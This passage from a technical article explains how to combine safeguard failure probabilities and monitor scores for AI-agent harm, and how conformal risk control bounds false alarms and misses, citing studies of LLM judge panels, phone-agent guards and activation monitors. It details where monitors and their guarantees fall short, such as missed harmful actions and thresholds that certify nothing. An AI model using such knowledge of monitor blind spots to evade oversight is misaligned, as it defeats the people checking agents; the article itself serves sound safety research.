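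Each method needs information that a simple product doesn't. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that the arrows in a Bayesian network are a strong assumption that is difficult to validate fully, and that choosing a suitable copula can be hard. If the dependencies in a model are invented, it may be no more accurate than a simple product, but readers can see where the assumption is.

### When a product is good enough

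Probabilities can be multiplied without assuming independence if each one is conditional on the earlier events. Touzet and colleagues quote a formula by Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability of misuse given that it exists, and the probability of harm given misuse. This is the chain rule, so it is exact as long as each number is estimated under its stated condition. An expert asked how often a second safeguard misses an attempt may think of attempts in general, but the chain rule requires the miss rate among attempts that got past the first.

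Rough products are also defensible when the factors are very uncertain. If each of five probabilities could be wrong by a factor of two, the product could be wrong by a factor of 32, so a correlation that changes the result by a factor of four is not the main problem. Kim and Potluri present their score as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and argue that it remains reliable for assessing safety measures because it always moves in the same direction as the risk. That is true only if the measures leave the dependence unchanged. Suppose a company can choose between a second safeguard that misses 8% of attempts and one that misses 15%. Multiplying by the first safeguard's 10% miss rate gives 0.8% and 1.5%, so the 8% safeguard looks better. But if the 8% safeguard misses only attempts that the first safeguard also misses, while the 15% safeguard's misses are independent of the first's, the true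 joint miss rates are 8% and 1.5%.

Uncertainty can itself create dependence. Suppose nobody knows whether both safeguards miss 1% of attempts or both miss 19%, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Each safeguard's expected miss rate is 10%, but the probability that both miss is the average of 0.01% and 3.61%, or 1.8%. A Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws the uncertain probabilities at random and multiplies them, gives an average of 1.8% only if it draws the two miss rates together. Drawing them separately gives 1%.

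A formula that assumes independence can underestimate or overestimate risk, depending on whether harm requires several failures or only one. If harm requires several failures at once, shared causes make the product of their probabilities too low. The product is cautious only if one failure makes the others less likely, as might happen when engineers train a second safeguard on the first one's misses. If one failure is enough, shared causes make the formula's estimate too high. Ten steps that each have a 5% chance of harm have a 40.1% chance of at least one harm if they are independent, and a lower chance if the failures share a cause. The union bound, which adds the ten probabilities to get 50%, is never too low as long as the 5% is correct.

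The same bound is useful for arguments that a system is safe. Touzet and colleagues note that simple ways of combining confidence in separate claims often rely on doubtful assumptions of independence. If a safety argument needs ten claims to hold and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten hold is about 60% if the claims are independent. Without assuming independence, that chance is at least 50%, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the ten 5% chances of error.

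A company can also choose factors that err toward overestimating the risk. Leaving a step out of a chain amounts to giving it a probability of 1, which can only raise the estimate. If the first safeguard misses at most 10% of cases, and tests show that the second misses at most half of those, the two together miss at most 5%, regardless of why their misses are related.

That conditional rate can often be measured when the joint rate isn't too small. The company could stage 1,000 attempted deletions on a copy of its data and run the second safeguard on those that the first misses. If 100 get past the first and 37 of these get past the second, the joint miss rate is 3.7%, with a 95% interval of about 2.6% to 5.1%. That interval excludes the 1% expected if the safeguards failed independently. Hard cases have to be as common among the staged attempts as among real ones. If the company staged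 only easy cases, it would measure a miss rate of 1% for each safeguard and would probably never see both fail.

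## Combining several monitors' scores for the same event

Each probability along a chain belongs to a different event. Two monitors that score the same task are estimating the probability of one event, so the product of their scores isn't a probability the company wants to know. If both give 0.50 for a deletion, multiplying the scores to get 0.25 treats one possible deletion as two that must both happen.

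Suppose 100 of the company's 1,000 clean-up tasks end in a deletion, so the base rate is 10%. Each of two monitors gives a score of 0.50 to 180 tasks, made up of 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 90 of the 900 harmless ones. Each monitor gives its other 820 tasks, 10 of them harmful, a score of 10/820, or 0.012. Both monitors are therefore calibrated.

If the second monitor repeats the first, both give 0.50 to the same 180 tasks, and half of those end in a deletion. If the two scores are instead independent among harmful tasks and also among harmless ones, both monitors give 0.50 to 90% of 90% of the harmful tasks, which is 81, and to 10% of 10% of the harmless ones, which is 9. The probability of a deletion is then 81/90, or 90%. Averaging the scores gives 50% in both cases, which is correct only when the second monitor repeats the first. Multiplying them gives 25%, which is wrong in both cases.

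Even if two monitors are each calibrated, the probability of harm when both give a score of 0.50 could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose each monitor gave 0.50 to 50 harmful and 50 harmless tasks. If the two sets overlap only on harmful tasks, every task with two scores of 0.50 is harmful, and if they overlap only on harmless tasks, none is.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

The 90% comes from a general rule. Bayes' theorem for two scores gives the odds of harm as

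$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid s_1,s_2)}{P(Y=0\mid s_1,s_2)}=\frac{P(s_1,s_2\mid Y=1)}{P(s_1,s_2\mid Y=0)}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where π is the base rate. If the scores are conditionally independent given the outcome, the first fraction on the right splits into a product of two likelihood ratios, one per monitor:

$$\Lambda_i=\frac{P(s_i\mid Y=1)}{P(s_i\mid Y=0)}$$

A likelihood ratio of 9 means that the score is nine times as common among harmful tasks as among harmless ones. For a calibrated score, it equals the odds of the score divided by the prior odds. Substituting this for both monitors gives

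$$\text{combined odds}=\frac{s_1}{1-s_1}\times\frac{s_2}{1-s_2}\bigg/\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Here each score has odds of 1 and the prior odds are 1/9, so the combined odds are (1 × 1) / (1/9) = 9, a probability of 90%. The company divides by the prior odds because both scores already include the base rate, which should count only once. With n monitors, it divides by the prior odds n − 1 times. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) derives the equivalent rule for judges that only vote. Each vote adds ln(a/(1 − a)) to the log odds or subtracts it, where a is the judge's accuracy.

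A score is evidence of harm if it is above the base rate in the monitor's calibration data, even if it is below 0.50. If both monitors are calibrated to the company's base rate of 10%, two scores of 0.30 together make a deletion 62% likely, assuming the evidence is conditionally independent. If both were calibrated on balanced data instead, a score of 0.50 would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and two of them would leave the probability at 10%. The company therefore has to convert all scores to its own base rate before it combines them.

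Conditional independence also differs from ordinary independence. Two useful monitors are never independent in the ordinary sense, because both tend to score harmful tasks higher. In the example, each monitor gives a score of 0.50 to 18% of tasks. Both give that score to the same task 9% of the time, but ordinary independence would imply 3.2%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Monitors often share some of their evidence. Suppose two monitors read the agent's command, but only the first reads its plan and only the second reads its activations. Each of these three pieces of evidence is three times as common among harmful tasks as among harmless ones, and they are conditionally independent given whether the task is harmful. Each monitor has two pieces, so its likelihood ratio is 9 and its calibrated score is 0.50. The three pieces together raise the odds from 1/9 to 27/9, which makes a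 deletion 75% likely. Multiplying the two monitors' likelihood ratios gives 90%, which is too high because it counts the command twice.

The error grows with the number of monitors. Ten exact copies that all give 0.50 would produce odds of 387 million to one that a task is harmful, although half of those tasks are harmless. The same error makes low scores too low, which is more dangerous. Two copies that both give 0.012 produce a combined probability of 0.0014, a ninth of the true frequency.

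Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much evidence agreement among language models provides. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the 319 of 1,000 items where all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges of the same accuracy, about 68%, would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. Two such judges who agreed would be right about 90% of the time, assuming the three labels are equally common and the judges' errors fall evenly on the two wrong ones. Agreement among the nine models therefore provided about as much evidence as agreement between two independent judges. Some of the shared errors may reflect debatable labels, because Kohli deliberately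 included many items on which people disagreed.

Li measured how double counting affects probabilities, using 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct answers. Adding the log-odds of 38 judges as if they were independent picked the correct answer 73.9% of the time, compared with 70.4% for a majority vote. But the combined probabilities had a log loss of 1.22, compared with 0.57 when the share of votes served as the probability. This was worse than answering 50% every time, which would give 0.69. Using only the three most accurate judges reduced the log loss to 0.50. On another benchmark, RewardBench, adding the log-odds of 104 judges also increased accuracy, from 90.2% to 93.6%, but raised the log loss from 0.35 to 0.41.

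Better estimates of each judge's accuracy don't solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that Dawid and Skene's classical method for estimating error rates from votes assumes the votes are conditionally independent given the true label, which is doubtful for models that share training data. In Kohli's tests, this method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) shows that weights based on conditional independence can remain suboptimal even with infinitely many judges. It proposes Ising models, which include terms for how strongly judges' votes depend on each other.

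### Why an average of calibrated scores isn't calibrated

Averaging avoids double counting, since the average of ten identical scores is that same score. But Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) prove in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated if at least two of them have positive weight.

The proof for two monitors takes only a few lines. Let M = wS₁ + (1 − w)S₂ be the average, with w between 0 and 1. Calibration implies E[YS₁] = E[S₁²] and E[YS₂] = E[S₂²], and expanding the square of M then gives

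$$E[YM]-E[M^2]=w(1-w)\,E\big[(S_1-S_2)^2\big]$$

If M were calibrated, the left side would be zero. But the right side is positive unless the two monitors always give the same score.

The sign also shows that the average is underconfident overall, meaning that harm is more frequent than a high average implies and less frequent than a low one implies. Intuitively, each monitor gives a moderate score because it lacks some of the evidence. When two monitors with different evidence both give 0.50, the combined evidence justifies a more extreme probability, but an average can't lie outside the range of the scores. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) also describes underconfidence that increases as forecasters differ more. It proposes trimming the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging. For rare harms, that could remove the score from the only monitor that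 detected the danger.

An uncalibrated average can still be more accurate than either monitor. Its Brier score is lower than the weighted mean of the two monitors' Brier scores by exactly the quantity on the right of the equation, however the monitors' errors are related. In the clean-up example, if the evidence is conditionally independent, each monitor has a Brier score of 0.055, the average 0.044, and the likelihood-ratio rule 0.025. A 1989 review by Clemen, cited in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, likewise found that combining predictions almost always made them more accurate.

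Ranjan and Gneiting recalibrate the weighted average of the forecasts. Their beta-transformed linear pool passes the average through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. As *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains, the curve leaves the average unchanged if both parameters are 1. If they are equal and greater than 1, it raises values above 0.5 and lowers those below. The weights and parameters come from a maximum-likelihood fit to labelled cases, and the individual forecasts needn't be calibrated beforehand.

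For rare harms, α and β usually have to differ. With equal parameters, an average of 0.50 stays at 0.50, but in the conditionally independent case it should become 0.90. The curve can also be too rigid to fit every average. The averages in the example are 0.50, 0.26 and 0.012, and the true frequencies are 0.90, 0.10 and 0.0014. A beta curve that matches the first two frequencies gives practically zero for the third. With enough labels, the company could instead recalibrate the average by binning. This works whether or not the monitors share evidence, because the labels show how often harm occurs when both scores are high.

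### Log-odds, extremising and the maximum

The table applies several rules to the clean-up tasks when the monitors' evidence is conditionally independent. The likelihood-ratio rule gives the true frequencies exactly.

| Scores | Tasks | True frequency | Average | Average of log-odds | Maximum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.50 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| One 0.50, one 0.012 | 180 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.006 |
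| Both 0.012 | 730 | 0.0014 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.0001 |
| Deletions forecast | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 72 | 144 | 24 |

If two monitors' scores are each calibrated on average, their ordinary average is too, so it forecasts the right total number of harmful events. This method needs no labels beyond those used to establish that each monitor is calibrated on average. **Averaging the log-odds** gives more influence to scores near 0 or 1. It treats the monitors as if together they had only as much evidence as one monitor, and the combined scores may not forecast the right total even when each monitor's scores do.

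**Extremising** moves a pooled probability further from some reference point. The natural reference point for harm is the base rate:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+a\times\text{average of}\left[\ln\frac{s_i}{1-s_i}-\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right]$$

The formula gives the average of the log-odds when a = 1 and the likelihood-ratio rule when a equals the number of monitors. Monitors that share some evidence need a value in between, such as 1.5 for the two that both read the agent's command. The company can fit the value of a on labelled tasks, which takes fewer labels than fitting a more flexible model. However, the formula assumes that one value suits every pair of scores, and monitors may share evidence about obvious deletions but have different evidence about subtle ones.

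Extremising around 0.50 instead of the base rate can push the combined probability below the individual scores even when those scores are evidence of harm. With a 10% base rate and a = 2, two scores of 0.30 combine to 0.16 when extremised around 0.50, but to 0.62 when extremised around the base rate.

The **maximum** seems cautious, but it is neither calibrated nor an upper bound. It gives 0.50 to 270 tasks in the example, and only 99 of them (37%) end in a deletion. Yet for the 90 tasks on which both monitors give 0.50, the true frequency is 0.90. Adding monitors makes the maximum less informative, because each has another chance to give a harmless task a high score. With ten conditionally independent monitors of this kind, a maximum of 0.50 would correspond to a harm frequency of about 15%. A company can still use it to decide which tasks to inspect, as long as it measures how often those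 tasks are harmful. (Taking the most cautious of several plausible theories, as some Bayesian methods do, rests on different assumptions.)

### Fitting one model to all the scores

With labelled tasks that every monitor has scored, the company doesn't have to choose a formula in advance. Logistic regression on the log-odds z₁ and z₂ of the two scores fits

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b+a_1z_1+a_2z_2$$

If the scores are calibrated and their evidence is conditionally independent, the right values are a₁ = a₂ = 1 and b = −ln(π/(1 − π)). If the second monitor only repeats the first, a₁ and a₂ should add up to 1, and b should be zero. Fitting the weights to labelled cases therefore estimates how much the second monitor adds. This method, called stacking, needs enough harmful cases to fit one weight per monitor. It also assumes that each monitor's score carries the same evidence whatever the other monitors'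 scores are.

A joint table avoids this assumption by recording the harm frequency for every combination of scores, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of monitors. Two monitors with three possible scores each have 9 combinations, and seven such monitors have 2,187. To show that harm occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 cases with a particular combination, the company needs about 3,000 harmless labelled cases with that combination.

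*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared the two approaches using seven language-model judges on four benchmarks with human labels. It measured squared error, which for yes-or-no outcomes is the Brier score and so reflects both calibration and separation. Simple models had lower error than joint tables in 16 of 20 combinations of benchmark and number of labels, and in 11 of them the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. On LLMBar, which tests whether judges can recognise answers that follow instructions, the error with 300 labels was 0.186 for the simple models and 0.203 for the tables. On a collection of human preferences between chatbots, the error with 400 labels was 0.232 for the simple models and 0.233 for the tables, both barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

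When the method was also applied to a safety task with all seven judges, 21% of the test cases had a combination of outputs that never occurred in the cases used to build the table. Selecting judges on held-out labels reduced the number used to an average of 4.5. A new kind of harm may produce a rare combination, and for those cases the table can only give the overall average.

The table did better when Zhu and colleagues constructed data in which the outcome depended on an interaction between six judges. Its squared error fell from 0.224 with 16 labels to 0.061 once there were enough labels to cover every combination. An additive model can't learn such a pattern because no single judge's output is informative. Zhu and colleagues recommend starting with simple models and using a table only if it does better on separate labels and few combinations are missing. By default, they use a quarter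 of the labels to choose candidate panels, half to fit the combinations and a quarter to select one of them.

Li argues for keeping weak judges in the panel when labels are available for recalibration. In theory, another judge can never raise the lowest achievable log loss. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because a model fitted to the labels can reverse its votes. But Li's experimental support for this is doubtful. Recalibrating the pooled score reportedly reduced the log loss on JudgeBench from 1.22 to 0.016, and elsewhere the paper reports a recalibrated accuracy above 99%. A curve applied to a single score shouldn't turn a panel that is right 74% of the time into one that is almost always right. This could happen if the data listed the correct answer in the same position in every pair, because the curve could then always choose that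 position. This wouldn't affect the losses before recalibration, which depend only on the probability the panel gave to the correct answer.

Stacking can also improve classification. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) fits a small neural network to the outputs of several safety classifiers, each using the internal activations of a different language model. The best combination of three had an average F1 of 87.7%, compared with 86.7% for the best single classifier. Combining different model families tended to work better than combining two models from the same family. As with WildGuard, a high F1 doesn't show that the scores are calibrated.

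### What an ensemble's average means

An ensemble's score is usually the average of its members' probabilities. There is a setting in which this is exactly right. Suppose several rival models of how harm arises are under consideration, and model m has probability w_m of being the correct one given the data so far. The probability of harm for input x is then

$$P(Y=1\mid x)=w_1p_1(x)+w_2p_2(x)+\dots+w_kp_k(x)$$

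where p_m(x) is the probability according to model m. If one model gives 0.90, the other gives 0.10, and the first is 80% likely to be correct, the probability of harm is 0.74. This is consistent with Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem because rival models aren't all calibrated. Multiplying likelihood ratios would be wrong here, since the models interpret the same evidence differently instead of contributing separate evidence.

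Having several members isn't enough for an ensemble to meet these conditions. Suppose a company trains one network from three random starting points, adds a network of a different design, and weights all four equally. The first design gets three quarters of the weight only because the company trained it three times. If the examples used to train all four networks included no deletions hidden in scripts, the average score will be too low for such deletions, whatever the weights.

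Weather services have long dealt with this problem. In *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005) explain that an ensemble's spread often indicates how large its error will be but tends to be too narrow, especially for conditions at the earth's surface, according to slides from the University of Washington (2009). Raftery and colleagues correct the bias of each forecast, place a probability distribution around it, and take a weighted average of the distributions. They start with the overconfidence that arises when an ensemble's members share errors, whereas the theorem concerns the underconfidence that results from averaging calibrated forecasts.

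Repeated answers from one model are an ensemble too. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), using eight scores instead of one raised a judge's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%. More than half of the gain came from the second score, and the last four added only 2.1 points. Repetition averages out random variation in the scores, but an error that the model makes every time remains. (The paper's "calibration" means showing the judge an example for comparison, not matching scores to frequencies.)

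Disagreement among the members is a separate quantity from the average. If the members have weights as above and p is their weighted average, the variance of the yes-or-no outcome splits into two parts:

$$p(1-p)=\text{average of }p_m(1-p_m)+\text{variance of }p_m$$

If every member gives 0.50, the first part is 0.25 and the second is zero. If half the members give 0 and half give 1, the first part is zero and the second is 0.25. The probability of harm is 0.50 in both cases, so the expected harm and the decision whether to block a single task are the same. Adding the disagreement to the probability, or multiplying it by the severity, would count uncertainty that the average already includes. Agreement among the members doesn't show that the average is right, either. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items.

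Disagreement does matter when the company plans for many tasks, because members that are wrong about one task may be wrong about all of them. This widens the range of possible totals, just as a shared cause does. Disagreement can also guide labelling. If half the members score each of 100 tasks 0, the other half score each task 1, and one side is right about all of them, running one task on a copy of the data would show which side is right.

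## Risk guarantees that do not need calibrated scores

A company that only has to decide which tasks to flag doesn't need a number it can use as a probability, which is what recalibrating a score or fitting a model to several scores is meant to produce. It can choose a threshold by counting how many labelled tasks fall on the wrong side of it. Under certain conditions, the company can use this count to bound how often the monitor will err on new tasks.

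Suppose an engineer has confirmed that 99 tasks were harmless, and the company wants to flag at most 5% of harmless tasks. It sets the threshold at the fifth-highest of the 99 scores and flags every task that scores above it. If the next harmless task is like the others, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to last among all 100. The monitor flags the task only if its score ranks in the top five, and the chance of that is at most 5%. This guarantee depends only on the order of the scores, so they needn't be probabilities.

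### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends this reasoning from false alarms to many other losses. Let L_i(λ) be the loss on labelled case i when the threshold is λ. The loss must never exceed some known bound B, and it must never rise as λ rises. The false-alarm loss meets both conditions. It is 1 if a harmless task scores above λ and 0 otherwise, so B is 1, and raising λ can only turn a 1 into a 0. For losses that shrink as the threshold falls, such as missed harms, λ is instead defined to rise as the threshold falls.

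The company first chooses a target α for the average loss. It then calculates the average loss R̂(λ) on its n labelled cases and takes the smallest λ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\;\le\;\alpha$$

The left side is the average loss over n + 1 cases if the new case had the largest possible loss. With 99 harmless tasks, k of them flagged, and a 5% target, the condition is (k + 1)/100 ≤ 0.05, so k can be at most 4. With 100 tasks, the limit is still four, because with five flags the false-alarm rate on new tasks could be 6/101, or 5.9%, even though five is exactly 5% of the 100 tasks. With fewer than 19 tasks, B/(n + 1) alone exceeds 5%, so no threshold meets the condition and the company has to use the most cautious setting, which for false alarms means flagging nothing.

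If λ̂ is the chosen threshold, the guarantee is

$$E[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)]\le\alpha$$

To prove it, suppose the new case's loss is also known, and let λ′ be the smallest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. The new case's loss can't exceed B, so any threshold that passes the company's test also keeps the average over all n + 1 cases at or below α, which means λ′ ≤ λ̂. Because the loss never rises with the threshold, the new case's loss at λ̂ is at most its loss at λ′.

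It remains to show that the expected loss at λ′ is at most α. The value of λ′ depends on the n + 1 cases as a collection and not on which of them is new. Exchangeability means that the joint distribution of the cases stays the same when their order changes, so each case in the collection is equally likely to be the new one. Given the collection, the new case's expected loss at λ′ is therefore

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda')+\dots+L_{n+1}(\lambda')}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

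Averaging over all possible collections completes the proof. (It also assumes that the most cautious threshold keeps every loss at or below α, and that the loss has no awkward jumps exactly at the chosen threshold.)

The argument does not use calibration. The correction is small. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1) when the cases are independent and their losses are never negative and don't jump at predictable thresholds.

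### On average or with high confidence

This guarantee is an average over the labelled cases as well as the new one, but the company draws its 99 tasks only once and keeps the resulting threshold. If no two scores tie and the tasks are independent, about 44% of possible samples of 99 tasks give a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 5%, and one in twenty gives a rate above 9%. Samples with lower rates offset these in the average, which helps a company with many monitors more than a company with one.

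Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, give a stronger guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the labelled cases, the true risk at the chosen threshold is at most α. Their method calculates an upper confidence bound on the risk at each threshold, then chooses the least cautious threshold for which this bound and the bounds at all more cautious thresholds are below α.

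Because the risk is monotone in the threshold, the method needs no correction for checking many thresholds. Let λ* be the threshold at which the true risk is exactly α. The method can choose a less cautious threshold than λ* only if the bound at λ* is below the true risk there, which happens with probability at most δ.

The table compares the two guarantees for a 5% limit on false alarms.

| Labelled harmless tasks | Flags allowed for 5% on average | Flags allowed for 5% with 95% confidence |
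|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | No threshold qualifies |
| 59 | 2 | 0 |
| 99 | 4 | 1 |
| 999 | 49 | 38 |

The last column uses the exact binomial bound, which Bates and colleagues recommend for losses that are either 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder bound, works for any loss between 0 and 1 and adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the average loss. With that bound, the company would need about 600 harmless tasks, ten times as many as with the exact bound, to certify a 5% limit even if it flagged none of them.

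High confidence also requires independent cases from the same distribution, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. If one update determines how the agent behaves for a whole month, that month's tasks may be exchangeable, but 99 of them provide evidence about only one update.

### Four risks that a threshold can limit

A 5% limit means little unless it specifies which cases the 5% refers to. Suppose the company blocks every task it flags and runs the rest. With its three-score monitor, it then has two sensible policies to choose from.

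| Risk | Share of | Top group flagged | Top and middle groups flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Harmless tasks | 0.4% | 9.1% |
| Misses | Harmful tasks | 47.4% | 7.9% |
| Errors among accepted tasks | Tasks that run | 0.55% | 0.10% |
| Overall harm | All tasks | 0.54% | 0.09% |

Flagging only the top group easily meets a 5% limit on false alarms but misses nearly half of the deletions. Only flagging every task meets a 5% limit on misses, because 9 of the 114 harmful tasks have the lowest score. Running every task without a monitor meets a 2% limit on overall harm, since only 1.14% of tasks then end in a deletion.

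The limits also need different labels, because a limit on misses requires labeled harmful tasks. To limit misses to 5% with 95% confidence, the company needs at least 59 of them. At its base rate, it would have to label about 5,200 random tasks to find that many. A 5% limit on false alarms with the same confidence takes 59 harmless tasks, which the company could label in a day.

### False alarms and misses on language-model outputs

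Schirmer and colleagues applied both kinds of guarantee to monitors that watch an output as it develops. At every step, a signal indicates how likely the output is to be safe or correct. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the signal drops below a fixed threshold, so whether it flags an output depends only on the lowest signal in that output. Because the calibration counts whole outputs instead of steps, the limit on false alarms accounts for the many chances of an alarm within one output.

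Two of the tests used solutions to problems from the mathematics dataset MATH. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. OpenAI's o3-mini labelled the final answers by comparing them with the known answers. The other two tests covered harmful content. One used conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave, with Llama Guard's probability of "safe" as the signal. The other used the FineHarm dataset and a small verifier trained to detect harm token by token.

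The false-alarm rate stayed within its limit for both guarantees in all these tests. As expected, thresholds guaranteed to meet the limit on average caught more bad outputs than those guaranteed to meet it with high confidence. Detection depended mostly on the signal. On FineHarm, the monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs, but with Llama Guard they caught fewer than 80% at any tolerated false-alarm rate. In the earlier comparison between a verifier and a model's own word probabilities, the weaker signal also kept to the false-alarm limit but caught only about half as many bad outputs. Even a monitor that scored outputs at random would meet a 5% limit on false alarms, but it would catch only 5% of the harmful outputs.

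Schirmer and colleagues compared the fixed threshold with a sequential test called e-valuator, which keeps a running likelihood ratio for failure against success. For a successful output, the true ratio has an average of 1 at every step, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The monitor can therefore check after every step, however long the output is. In practice the ratio has to be estimated with classifiers fitted to labelled data, which is probably why this version exceeded its limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions.

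On the mathematics problems, the sequential tests caught more wrong solutions than the fixed thresholds but took longer to raise an alarm. The fixed thresholds raised alarms about halfway through the solution on average. The average delay includes only the bad outputs that a monitor catches, so a monitor that detects only the most obvious failures can appear fast.

The method also kept misses within the chosen limit on the mathematics problems, but it raised many false alarms when the limit was strict. The correction term is then 1/(n₀ + 1), where n₀ is the number of wrong solutions in the calibration set. A better model produces fewer wrong solutions, so someone has to label more solutions to find enough of them.

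### Harmful actions by phone agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) limits overall harm by agents that operate a phone. Before each tap or keystroke, a model called the Guardian scores the risk of that action on the current screen. If the score is at or below a threshold τ, the agent acts. Otherwise a second model decides whether to ask the user, reconsider or abort. The Guardian's training gives extra weight to harmful actions, so its scores are unlikely to be probabilities, but conformal risk control doesn't require probabilities.

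The loss is 1 if an action is harmful and the agent executes it, and 0 otherwise. Lowering τ never increases this loss, so the theorem applies and the expected loss is at most α. Feng and colleagues say that with α = 1%, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. The actual guarantee is weaker, because the loss is averaged over all proposed actions, including those the agent didn't execute. If the agent executes only a fifth of its proposals, 5% of the actions it executes could be harmful without exceeding the limit.

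In an ablation on 1,075 held-out steps, the calibrated threshold kept risk well below the 5% target. The main test used Phone-Harm, a new benchmark with 150 harmful and 150 benign tasks. On the harmful tasks, CORA's reported harm rate was 4.4%, compared with 3.6% for AutoGLM, a phone agent tested without CORA. CORA was much better at deciding when to intervene, with an F1 of 85.3% compared with 39.6%. It also intervened needlessly more often on these tasks (19.2% compared with 1.6%), though on only 0.4% of benign ones. An agent that meets a risk limit therefore doesn't necessarily cause less harm than one without the safeguard. The theorem also doesn't cover this test, because people wrote the Phone-Harm tasks separately from the calibration data.

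### Errors among the cases that pass

Users often care most about the error rate among accepted cases, such as the share of executed actions that do harm. This risk is harder to limit because raising the acceptance threshold removes correct answers as well as wrong ones, so the error rate among the remaining cases can go up or down.

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, show the difficulty in a formula. Let A be 1 if the system accepts an answer and W be 1 if the answer is wrong. The error rate among accepted answers is at most α exactly when

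$$E[A\,(W-\alpha)]\le 0$$

as long as the system accepts some answers. An accepted wrong answer contributes 1 − α, and an accepted right one contributes −α. A stricter threshold can therefore increase the loss by rejecting a right answer, which breaks the monotonicity that the proof needs. Without monotonicity, Angelopoulos and colleagues show, the expected loss of their method can come arbitrarily close to its maximum B.

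*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares two standard repairs. One replaces each case's loss with the largest loss it would have at that threshold or any stricter one. This keeps the exact guarantee for any number of cases, but here it makes an accepted right answer contribute 0 instead of −α, so nothing can offset the correction term and the system has to reject everything. The other repair applies the same step to the average loss. It is less strict, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of many labelled cases.

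Lin and Dong used the repair based on the average loss. With a 15% target, the system answered 46.2% of a set of conversational questions with an error rate of 14.3%, and 58.7% of a set of medical questions with an error rate of 13.8%. The share answered was six to seven percentage points lower with a method based on Hoeffding's bound. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) looks for guarantees that don't need monotonicity. It splits the original proof into two steps. The first shows that a monotone loss makes the choice of threshold stable when one case is left out, and the second shows that this stability is enough to control the risk. Other stable methods could therefore have guarantees too.

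High-confidence bounds avoid the problem for a threshold fixed in advance, because the accepted cases are then independent draws with a single error rate. SafeGround (Wang et al.) applies such a bound to the clicks of computer agents and passes uncertain clicks to a stronger model. Its best reported gain in accuracy over the stronger model alone was 5.4 percentage points, with the error rate among accepted clicks limited to 34%. That limit may be acceptable for finding the right button but not for approving payments.

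SafeGround chooses the largest threshold whose bound is below the limit. Since the risk isn't monotone, a bound that is valid for one fixed threshold may not be valid for the best threshold chosen from many. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) addresses this for language models that grade answers. The judge gives its verdict if it is confident, searches the web if it isn't, and abstains if it is still unsure. The paper proves the guarantee for one fixed pair of thresholds. For a search over many pairs, it also reports a stricter version that divides δ by the number of pairs. If each threshold has 1,000 candidate values, there are a million pairs, and the upper bound after n accepted cases without an error rises from 3/n to about 17/n.

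### High AUROC, few detections

Gao tested whether monitors that read a model's activations can work under certified false-alarm limits, which require 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is within the limit. By the calculation behind the 3/n bound, even the highest score among the harmless calibration cases can serve as the threshold only with at least 29 independent cases for a 10% limit, 59 for a 5% limit or 299 for a 1% limit. With fewer cases, Gao's procedure sets no threshold, so the monitor raises no alarms.

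| Data and monitor | Harmless calibration cases | AUROC | Caught at 5% limit | Caught at 10% limit | False alarms at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs, text and activations | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals, text and activations | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, text and activations | 100 | 0.799 | 2.6% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| AgentDojo, mean activation | 100 | 0.922 | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
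| ST-WebAgentBench, text and activations | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

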